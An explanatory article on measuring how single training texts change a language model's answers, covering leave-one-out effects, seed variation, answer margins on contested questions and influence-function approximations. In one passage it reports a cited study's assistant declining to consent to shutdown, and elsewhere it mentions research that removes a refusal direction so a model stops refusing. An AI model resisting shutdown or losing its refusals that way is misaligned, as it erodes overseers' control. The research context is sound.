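# How reliably influence functions measure one training text's effect on a model's answers

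## What it means for one text to change a model's answer

Training data attribution is the area of machine-learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers usually ask how the model would behave if some of that data had been missing. With a language model, the missing data may be as little as one essay among billions of texts, and the behaviour may be as narrow as the answer to one question. The direct test would be to train the model again without the essay, but for a large model this takes a great deal of computation. Researchers therefore mostly use influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, and related methods. These methods use gradients to estimate the essay's effect without retraining, and the estimate is called an influence score. Judging that estimate requires a clear definition of the effect, which is harder to give for a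 single text than it sounds.

### How a language model is trained

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because such products become very small, researchers work with their logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. The loss on a text measures how poorly the model predicted it. For each token, the loss is the negative of the log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when that token had a probability of one half, and 3.0 when it had a probability of one in twenty.

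These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which even small language models have millions. Training begins from random weights. At each step the training program takes a batch of texts, computes the loss on them, and computes the gradient of that loss, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the simplest version of this step as

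$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at step $k$, $B$ for the number of texts in the batch, $z_{ki}$ for the $i$-th of those texts, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Each time a text comes up in training, it is one term in one of these sums. It shifts the weights a little at that step, and every later step then starts from slightly different weights than it otherwise would have.

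Researchers often use the Pythia models for such studies, and the models' training data is public. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale of their training. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at 154 points during training. Many attribution methods need several checkpoints.

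Pretraining is training of this kind on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should reply. A commercial chatbot has normally gone through both, so after an essay in the pretraining data affects the weights, later training changes them further.

### Taking the text out and training again

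Suppose the question is whether cities should cap rents, and the text is an essay in favour of caps. The answer margin, which is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", is a convenient measure of the model's position. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a margin of +0.62 means "Yes" is almost 1.9 times as probable as "No". We call the question, together with the answers whose probabilities we measure, the query.

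The leave-one-out effect of the essay is the change in this margin when a developer removes the essay from the training data and trains the model again. With $D$ for the training data, $z$ for the essay and $m$ for the margin of the resulting model,

$$\text{effect}(z) = m(D) - m(D \setminus z)$$

so that a positive effect means the essay pushed the model towards "Yes". Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence with this sign. Bae and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, and a reader who compares published numbers has to check which convention they follow.

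The formula treats the model as a function of the data alone. That would be correct if the loss had a single lowest point and training always reached it, but neither condition generally holds for neural networks. The model also depends on the initialization, which is the random weights from which training starts, and on the data order, which determines which texts share a batch and when each batch is used. Software draws both from a random number generator, which is started with a number called the seed. One seed may control the initialization, the order, or both, and published results are hard to interpret when they don't specify which. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists both initialization and data order as ways the seed can affect fine-tuning. In the Pythia software, a new seed changes the sequences as well as their order, because the program shuffles documents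 before packing them into sequences. Each seed therefore produces sequences that no other run contains.

Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can get similar test scores while answering many of the questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, varying initialization and batch composition together. Overall accuracy on standard tests was much the same for nearly every seed, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These models are small by current standards, and agreement may well improve with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of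 larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

"The model without this essay" is therefore many models, one for every combination of initialization and order. A developer who trains once with the essay under one seed, and once without it under another, cannot separate the effect of the essay from the effect of the seed. Even with the same seed, every later batch changes if the later texts move up one place to fill the gap. Experimenters who measure single-text effects by retraining avoid this by leaving the gap open. In *LoRIF* (2026), for example, the batch that loses its text runs with seven texts instead of eight. Some earlier work instead trained the finished model for some extra steps without the text, which takes less compute than retraining. Bae and colleagues warn that the result may then reflect the extra steps more than the missing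 text, especially if the model had not fully converged.

Even retraining a model without the text gives results that vary between runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) varied the initialization with the data order held fixed, and also varied the order, and found that leave-one-out scores agreed only weakly from run to run. This happens because one text usually has little effect on a model, and the ordinary variation between runs can easily be larger than that effect. Averaging over more runs helps, but slowly. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, the number of models needed grows at least with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many models.

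### One run, the average, and the spread

The table gives made-up margins for the rent question. Each seed fixes the initialization and data order, and each row compares two runs that differ only in the essay. The effects are exaggerated to make the pattern easier to see, since a single essay would hardly change a real model's margin this much.

| Seed | Margin with the essay | Margin without it | Effect in that run |
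|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.62 | +0.19 | +0.43 |
| 2 | −0.21 | +0.08 | −0.29 |
| 3 | +0.48 | +0.12 | +0.36 |
| 4 | −0.09 | +0.21 | −0.30 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

Under seed 1 the essay raised the margin by 0.43, and under seed 2 it lowered it by 0.29. Each figure is correct for its own run. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. To measure it, one removes the text from the step at which the model trained on it, keeps the initial weights and every other batch the same, and completes the training run. The result depends on when the text appeared and what came after it. In their example, a passage about quantum computing that appears early in training loses much of its influence if many similar passages follow, because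 they can teach the model the same things, but keeps it if there are few others. This dependence matters more because large language models often go through their data only once.

The average effect over the four runs in the table is +0.05. This average describes the training procedure, and the effect in any particular model may be quite different, as it is in all four runs here. Four runs are also too few to establish the average, because the effects vary so much that its standard error is about 0.20, four times the average.

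In the table, the essay mostly changes the spread of the margins. Without it, all four models lean slightly towards "Yes". With it, two lean clearly towards "Yes" and two towards "No", and the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.41. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should cover such changes, and they define a text's influence as the difference between the whole distribution of outcomes with the text and without it. One can measure this as a difference in means, which is the average effect, or as a difference in variances. Another measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the outcomes in one set to turn it into the other. For the four made-up runs, that distance is about 0.31, while the mean shifts by 0.05. In their small regression experiment, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed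 the distribution most. The second removal shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more.

The average and spread of the margin across seeds don't show how a text changed the answer in any one run. For example, an essay could move the margin from −0.5 to +0.5 under one seed and from +0.5 to −0.5 under another. Both models' answers would reverse, but the average and spread would stay the same.

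No single number can rank texts for every purpose. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one data point raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing another raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first point, since removing the second will most likely make no difference, but a developer who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

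### What a contested question adds

For a factual question, the obvious measure is the probability of the correct answer, and a text that raises it has helped. The rent question has no correct answer to use as a reference, so someone has to choose the two answers that define the margin. The sign of an effect can be interpreted only relative to that choice.

Many texts also bear on a contested question at once. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in training data with those that models express on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation across whole bodies of text cannot isolate the effect of any one text, but the result is what one would expect if models pick up the overall leaning of their training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence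 Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined models of up to 52 billion weights and also found that influence on a typical reply was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. The effect of one essay on rent caps must therefore be detected among those of thousands of others, some of which make the same case and could largely replace it.

The effect of a small change in the margin also depends on how evenly balanced the answers already are. If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, raising the margin from 0 to 0.1 takes the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 52.5%, and a model that always gives its likelier answer may switch answers. Starting from a margin of 4, the same increase adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. A single essay is therefore most likely to show an effect on a nearly balanced model, but a change of seed can alter that model's answer just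 as easily. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran several fine-tuning procedures under three seeds and recorded how far each model agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ran from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the procedure, so an allowance for seed variation that suits one set-up may be much too small for another.

### Who needs which quantity

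Researchers who trace a behaviour usually start from a model that already exists. Grosse and colleagues took a dialogue in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down, and searched pretraining data for the passages that most influenced that reply. For their largest model, the top result was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave. Explaining why this assistant replied as it did requires the effect in its own training run, which the scores don't fully capture because they came from pretrained models and the assistant was fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect in a model's own training run is also the relevant one for companies that deploy a specific model. The claim that stories of this sort tend to produce such replies is about the average effect across training runs, and one run is only weak evidence for it.

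Authors and advocates mostly care about models that nobody has trained yet. They cannot know the random seed or the order of the training texts, so they need the average effect. A cautious advocate would also look at the spread, since a text that helps on average may have the opposite effect in a sizeable share of runs. For this reason, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) computed their scores under five training orders in *Small edits, large models*, a study of volunteers' edits to Wikipedia articles on animal welfare. Advocates also tend to act through many texts together, and one cannot safely add up single effects to get the effect of a group, because similar texts can replace one another. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) even treats attribution to whole datasets as a prerequisite for attribution of a single output.

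The quantity an auditor needs depends on the claim being examined. A complaint about a released product concerns one run. A developer's assurance that its training procedure yields balanced answers concerns both the average and the spread across runs, since a procedure with widely scattered results can still produce one well-behaved model by luck. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. They could choose the quantity in the same way. Using the made-up runs above, one party could report that the essay moved the model by +0.43, another that it moved it by −0.30, and a third that it did almost nothing, all without misstating a number. An auditor can prevent this by having the parties name the quantity and the seeds before anyone computes a score.

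## Turning a contested question into something measurable

Retraining experiments and influence functions both reduce a model's answer to a single number, so a researcher must first decide which number to use. For a question such as whether cities should cap rents, the usual candidates are the loss on one fixed answer, the answer margin between two opposed answers, and the share of sampled replies that take a given side. The choice can change which texts rank as most influential. Gradient methods also need a differentiable measure, one that changes smoothly with the model's weights.

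### Loss, margin and share of replies

Most attribution research uses the loss on one answer, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. The researcher chooses a reply, perhaps a paragraph in favour of rent caps that the model produced, and computes the model's loss on it. This loss is differentiable and works for replies of any length, but every token of the reply counts towards it. In an eighty-token paragraph, only a handful of tokens may commit it to a side. A training text can lower the loss on the rest by making housing-policy vocabulary or the paragraph's style more probable.

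The answer margin is also differentiable, since it is the difference between two log-probabilities. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how models learn grammar, with pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. For opinions, too, "Rent caps are a good idea" and "Rent caps are a bad idea" make a better pair than a one-word "Yes" and a paragraph of objections, because whatever the two answers have in common affects both log-probabilities and largely cancels out in the difference.

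The share of replies that take a given side is the measure closest to what users see. The researcher asks the model the question many times and sorts the replies by the side they take. This also captures evasive and qualified replies, which a two-way margin misses. But the count is not differentiable, because a slight change in the weights has no effect on it until a reply flips, and then it jumps. Dai and colleagues rejected accuracy as a measure for the same reason. The probability that a reply takes the chosen side does change smoothly, and the researcher can estimate its gradient by averaging the gradients of the sampled replies' log-probabilities, with zero for every reply that doesn't take that side. Such estimates are noisy, so a margin is more practical.

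Counting replies requires many samples, even when nobody needs a gradient. A margin change of 0.1 produces a shift from 50% to 52.5%, and an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level would take about 6,300 replies from each of the two models. The margin has no sampling error because the software calculates it directly from the probabilities.

A margin between two short answers is only a proxy for what the model would write. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr measured refusals by the log-probability of the opening "I can't", combining two versions with different apostrophe characters. About 88% of the refusals in their labelled data fitted this measure, so a training text that mainly promotes other ways of refusing would get too low a score. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Huang and Cai compared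 the log-odds between two verdicts with the verdicts in sampled replies, usually 21 per condition. The two agreed less well for some base models and intermediate training stages, so it is worth checking a margin against sampled replies from the same model before using it to compute any scores.

### Subtracting one influence from another

Suppose that training on a text $z$ changed the final weights by $\Delta\theta_z$. If the change is small, its effect on any differentiable measure $\phi$ is approximately

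$$\text{effect on } \phi \approx \nabla\phi(\theta)^\top \Delta\theta_z$$

Influence functions estimate $\Delta\theta_z$, and that estimate doesn't depend on which $\phi$ the researcher chose. For the answer margin $m = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$, the gradient of the difference is the difference of the gradients, so

$$\nabla m^\top \Delta\theta_z = \nabla \log p(\text{Yes})^\top \Delta\theta_z - \nabla \log p(\text{No})^\top \Delta\theta_z$$

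So the influence on the margin is the influence on "Yes" minus the influence on "No". Sindlinger and colleagues call this the influence contrast. They tested it on grammar and facts, comparing it with a ranking by influence on the correct answer alone.

These invented figures show how much the subtraction can matter. Without any of the three texts, the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.25 to "No", and 0.45 to replies that begin in some other way.

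| Text | Effect on log p(Yes) | Effect on log p(No) | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election questionnaire with one-word answers on housing | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Essay in favour of rent caps | +0.06 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Article against rent caps, in question-and-answer form | +0.05 | +0.12 | −0.07 |

The questionnaire raises the probability of "Yes" to about 0.36 and of "No" to about 0.30, because it teaches the model to answer questions on housing in one word rather than at length. Measured by its effect on "Yes" alone, it is three times as influential as the essay, although it leaves the model's stance almost unchanged. The article's score on "Yes" is even more misleading, because it is positive even though the article moves the model towards "No".

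The subtraction is exact only if both scores are on the same scale. Many methods rescale their scores so that texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Dai and colleagues divide by a measure of the size of the training text's gradient. This divisor is the same for both answers, so the subtraction is still exact. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale the query's gradient, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. Each answer then has its own divisor, so the difference between the two scores is no longer proportional to the score on the margin. Computing the gradient of the margin first and rescaling afterwards avoids this problem.

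A similar problem arises when a researcher combines many queries. Dai and colleagues turned each margin into a loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a margin into a probability. The gradient of this loss gives each query the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 for a margin of +2 and 0.88 for a margin of −2. Queries that the model gets wrong, or only just gets right, count most. This weighting suits grammar, where one sentence is correct. On a contested question, the weights would depend on which side the researcher happened to label positive. Swapping the labels could then reorder the texts, whereas under a plain average of margins it only reverses the sign of each text's influence.

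### Scores that follow the topic instead of the stance

A text can score highly on a query because it shares a feature that often accompanies the one being studied. For example, an essay on rent caps can score highly on a query about rent caps because they share a subject, whichever side the essay takes. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that scores based on the loss for a single reply are especially prone to this. They point to earlier work in which BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, matched or beat influence methods at finding the texts behind a fact.

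Kowal and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. To see what the influential training data had in common, they grouped it using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable themes. Loss-based scores led to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, which have little to do with violent revenge.

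Their alternative measures a concept inside the model. When a model processes an input $x$, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations $a(x)$. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in these numbers that tracks a trait, for instance by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate examples that show the trait from examples that don't. The measure is then

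$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

and its gradient takes the place of the gradient of the loss, while the rest of the calculation stays the same. For the revenge query, this led to training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by removing high-scoring data and retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on four datasets that each mixed harmful and harmless examples in equal parts. In all four, concept scores were better than loss-based scores at finding the examples that made the model "evil", as judged by another language model. On a dataset of real conversations, concept scores did better when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept only a very small part, concept scores did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error. A version that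 compares activations with the direction and uses no gradients ran about twenty times faster, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which have little to do with the trait being measured. For three of the four mixed datasets, concept scores and loss-based scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so the choice of measure alone changes much of the ranking.

These tests covered "evil" and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). A stance on a policy may be harder to isolate. If the examples in favour of rent caps are also angrier than those against, or more left-wing in general, a probe may pick up the anger or the general politics. A direction can also track a trait without affecting what the model writes. Habibi and colleagues ran into this when they looked for the layer that controls refusal. After they removed the direction from the layer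 that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the model still refused 56% of harmful test prompts. At the layer they chose instead, removing the direction stopped every refusal, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts, although they tested only 16 prompts of each kind. A researcher could test a direction for "favours rent caps" in the same way, and should distrust it if adding it hardly moves the answer margin.

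The margin deals with topic more simply, by comparing two answers on the same topic. The sentences that Dai and colleagues found most influential shared only slightly more vocabulary with the queries than random sentences did. But those queries were about grammar, and opinion queries could behave differently. A margin computed from a single prompt still depends on how that prompt is worded.

### How much depends on the prompt

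Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer Yes or No", and the model tends to choose whichever option comes first. The margin combines the model's preference about rent caps with its preference for the first option. A text might raise the first preference by 0.01 and the second by 0.20. Its effect on the margin is then +0.21 with this prompt and −0.19 with "Answer No or Yes". Averaging the two cancels the effect of option order and leaves +0.01, the text's effect on the stance.

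Huang and Cai measured how much the order of the options matters. They gave models 240 short first-person accounts and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Swapping the two options hardly changed the average probability of "wrong", but it often changed the probability for individual accounts. The standard deviation of the change across accounts was typically 0.10, and in three released models it was between 0.48 and 0.56. Shifts in opposite directions cancel across a large set of questions, but they can't in a study of one contested question.

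If a researcher gives the same prompt to a model trained with the text and one trained without it, a constant preference for the first option cancels out. But the text's effect may still depend on which option comes first. Huang and Cai studied a related effect by measuring, for each account, how far a model shifted when a user disagreed with a verdict the model had supposedly already given. They then checked whether the accounts with the largest shifts under one order of the options also had the largest shifts under the other. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median across released models was 0.75 with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and 0.85 in each model's own chat format.

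Some models were far less consistent. For Apertus v1 8B, reliability was 0.09 across orders but 0.98 across two wordings of the user's opinion, so rewording the prompts alone would not have revealed the problem. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, reliability across orders was −0.01 when Huang and Cai measured effects as changes in probability and 0.71 when they used log-odds. Probabilities near 0 or 1 can change little, so an account can look insensitive because the model already leans strongly one way. This is a further reason to work with margins. All these figures concern a remark made during a conversation, and the effect of a training text could be more or less stable.

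Influence scores also depend on the sample of prompts. Habibi and colleagues scored 200 fine-tuning examples by their effect on a simple statistical model of refusal, which predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the language model's internal activity. They fitted the statistical model to several samples of prompts and compared the resulting scores. Between two large, overlapping samples of harmful prompts (5,326 and 3,986), the rank correlation of the scores was 0.86, and 40 of the top 50 examples were the same. When half of the prompts were harmless, the correlation with the harmful-only samples fell to between 0.63 and 0.72.

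Smaller samples gave less stable results. With three samples of 2,000 prompts each, any two fitted models shared between two and four of their five most heavily weighted features, and between 11 and 14 of their top 20. These are features of the statistical model rather than training texts, but the scores of the training examples were unstable too. In one sample, the examples that taught refusal scored about one standard deviation below those that taught compliance, and in another they scored slightly above. A margin doesn't require fitting a model to the prompts and may need far fewer of them, but these results are a reason to compare the rankings from at least two separate sets of prompts.

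### Stance across many questions

Political scientists and computational linguists have dealt with the same problem when measuring models' political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as a proposal to make childcare free for at least three days a week. Each statement belonged to one or more of eight policy issues. The researchers wrote three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning for each statement. They combined all six versions with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each of the 72 prompts, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. For each issue, they averaged the answers into a stance between −1 and 1, where a value near zero means the model's answers varied between agreeing and disagreeing.

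A language model labeled sampled documents from the training data as supporting or opposing each policy. A dataset with $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing documents has a stance of $(S-O)/(S+O)$. The correlation of 0.88 is between the models' stances and the stances of their training data. It was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were invalid.

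This method cannot attribute an answer to a text. If a dataset has 6,000 documents for a policy and 4,000 against, its stance is 0.2, and removing one supporting essay changes that to 0.19992. Removing any other supporting document would make the same difference, whatever its content. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match those of a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as those of its own. The researchers describe the link between data and model stances as an association and don't claim that changing the data would shift the model's stances.

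The varied prompts are still useful for attribution. Gradient methods can't use the sampled answers, but a researcher can compute an answer margin for each prompt.

### A procedure for one question

For the question of rent caps, the smallest balanced set has four prompts.

| Prompt | Answer in favour of caps | Answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Should cities cap rents? Answer Yes or No. | Yes | No |
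| Should cities cap rents? Answer No or Yes. | Yes | No |
| Should cities leave rents to the market? Answer Yes or No. | No | Yes |
| Should cities leave rents to the market? Answer No or Yes. | No | Yes |

For every prompt, a positive margin means the model leans towards caps. If a text makes the model more likely to say "Yes" to everything, it raises the first two margins and lowers the last two, and the average stays the same. A stronger preference for the first option cancels out in the same way.

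1. Write several paraphrases of both questions, and use each with both answer orders. Choose them before computing any scores, and set some aside. Dai and colleagues selected influential sentences with one set of sentence pairs and measured the effect of removing them on another, which guards against results that hold only for the prompts used in the search.

2. Check the margins against sampled replies. If the model rarely begins a reply with either "Yes" or "No", choose answers that it does give, or a pair of short sentences.

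3. Average the margins and compute the text's score on the average. This equals the average of its scores on the separate prompts, provided that nobody has rescaled those scores prompt by prompt. Keep the separate scores as well, because an average of +0.05 means less if half of the prompts give a negative score.

4. Score the same text on control queries about the same subject on which there is no dispute. One might ask whether a rent cap limits what landlords can charge, where the answer is "Yes", and whether it limits what tenants can earn, where the answer is "No", again in both orders. Huang and Cai used a control for a similar reason: at one stage of OLMo-3 7B's training, the model dropped its supposed earlier verdict 46% of the time after a user remark that expressed no opinion at all. If an essay moves the control margins about as much as the contested ones, its score probably reflects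 what it taught the model about rent caps, or about answering such questions, and is weak evidence of an effect on the model's stance.

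## Computing an influence score from the finished model

Influence functions estimate $\Delta\theta_z$, the difference a text made to the final weights. They use the finished model and the training data, and need no record of the training run. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depended on a single observation. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

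### Turning down the weight of one text

Suppose that training found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ texts,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Instead of deleting the text $z$ at once, one can fade it out by subtracting a small multiple $\epsilon$ of its loss:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

This gives the original weights at $\epsilon = 0$. At $\epsilon = 1/N$, the loss on $z$ drops out of the average, giving the model trained without $z$. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the shift in the minimum as follows.

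1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$.

2. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the loss curves around $\theta^*$.

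3. Solving for the derivative gives $\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Multiplying by $1/N$ gives the estimated shift in the weights when the text disappears.

The gradient of the margin $m$ converts this shift into a change in the answer. Since the leave-one-out effect is the margin with the text minus the margin without it, the sign reverses:

$$\text{effect}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

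The factor $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ points in the direction in which the text's own loss rises fastest. Removing the text moves the weights roughly that way, because training no longer rewards the model for predicting it. The inverse Hessian adjusts this movement for the rest of the data. The weights barely move in directions that many other texts constrain, because the loss curves steeply there, and they move further in directions that few texts constrain. The factor $\nabla m$ then converts the movement into a change in the margin. If removing an essay on rent caps moves the weights in a direction that lowers the margin, the product of the three factors is negative. The minus sign makes the essay's score positive, which means that the essay pushed the model towards "Yes".

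### A model with one weight

A simple example is a model whose single weight $\theta$ is its prediction of a number. The training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on a number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives $\theta^* = 4$. Retraining without the 10 gives 2.5, a change of −1.5.

The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on the 10, which is $\theta^* - z = 4 - 10 = -6$, a Hessian of 1, and $N = 5$. This gives an estimated shift of $\frac{1}{5} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.2$, which is a fifth too small.

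The gap arises because the formula extends a curve as a straight line. The exact minimum is $\theta(\epsilon) = (4 - 10\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, and its slope steepens from −6 at the start to about −9.4 when the 10 is completely removed. Removing the 10 takes away its contribution to the curvature, so the total curvature falls from 1 to 0.8, but the formula keeps the original value. Dividing −1.2 by 0.8 gives the correct −1.5.

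The straight line also gives adding and removing a text equal and opposite effects. By the formula, adding a second 10 should raise the guess by 1.2, but the true mean rises by only 1, from 4 to 5. A language model is likely to behave similarly, learning less from a second copy of an essay than from the first.

With a thousand numbers instead of five, the estimate for a mean would be off by only 0.1%. But the error can be large even with a large dataset if only one text constrains some combination of weights, because removing that text removes all the curvature along that combination.

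### Why the formula fails for a neural network

The derivation assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches one. The gradient at the final weights is therefore not zero, and the first step of the derivation fails. Many different sets of weights may also fit the data equally well, in which case there is no unique minimum to track.

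Inverting the Hessian causes further problems. In a direction where the loss is flat, the formula divides by zero. In a direction where the curvature is negative, it reverses the sign of the text's contribution. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the plain formula as undefined for modern networks. Such directions are common. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that most curvatures in these networks are close to zero, and that the most negative curvature in their own image classifier was about −5.

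The Hessian is also far too large to store or invert directly. It has one entry for every pair of weights, which makes $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, every curvature becomes positive and the matrix has an inverse. For Schioppa and colleagues' classifier, $\lambda$ would have to be above 5, while the regularisation in their experiments was around 0.0001.

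Most current methods therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\left(A_1^\top C_1 A_1 + \dots + A_N^\top C_N A_N\right)$$

where $A_i$ describes how the network's outputs on text $i$ respond to its weights, and $C_i$ describes how the loss curves as those outputs change. This leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For the usual language-model loss, the remaining curvature is never negative, so $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse for any positive $\lambda$.

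The size of a score depends on the damping. In the example of the mean, $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks the estimated shift from −1.2 to −1.09, and $\lambda = 1$ halves it to −0.6. With more than one weight, damping can also change the ranking. Suppose that a query depends equally on two directions, one with a curvature of 10 and the other with a curvature of 0.01. Text A has a strong gradient of 4 in the steep direction. Text B has a weak gradient of 0.5 in the flat one. Leaving out the factor $1/N$ and choosing signs that make both scores positive gives these results:

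| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of text A | Score of text B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Without damping, text B's score is more than a hundred times text A's, but at $\lambda = 10$ text A's score is four times text B's. With very heavy damping, the curvature has almost no effect and the scores are proportional to the gradients. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer of their language models to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. This rule is reasonable, but it is still a choice, and a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the damping used. Recomputing the score with several values of $\lambda$ shows how much it depends on the damping.

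### Making the inverse affordable

An influence score requires only the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient, not the whole inverse. A researcher can compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla m$ once for a query and then take its dot product with the gradient of each text, which avoids solving a new linear system for every text.

Koh and Liang approximated the product iteratively with an algorithm called LiSSA. For a single weight with curvature $c$ between 0 and 1, LiSSA starts from 1 and at each step multiplies the current value by $1-c$ and adds 1. With $c = 0.5$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching $1/c = 2$. When the curvature is close to zero in some directions, this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. LiSSA must also start over for each new query.

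K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the large matrix with products of small ones. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own block of $G$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, that block has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC also assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two matrices of a million entries each can describe the block, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. The block can then be inverted by inverting these two smaller matrices.

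EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, drops part of that assumption. It takes the principal directions of curvature from K-FAC but measures the curvature along each of them directly from gradients. For the example layer, this adds a million numbers. It also makes damping simple, because the software adds $\lambda$ to each measured curvature and divides by the sum.

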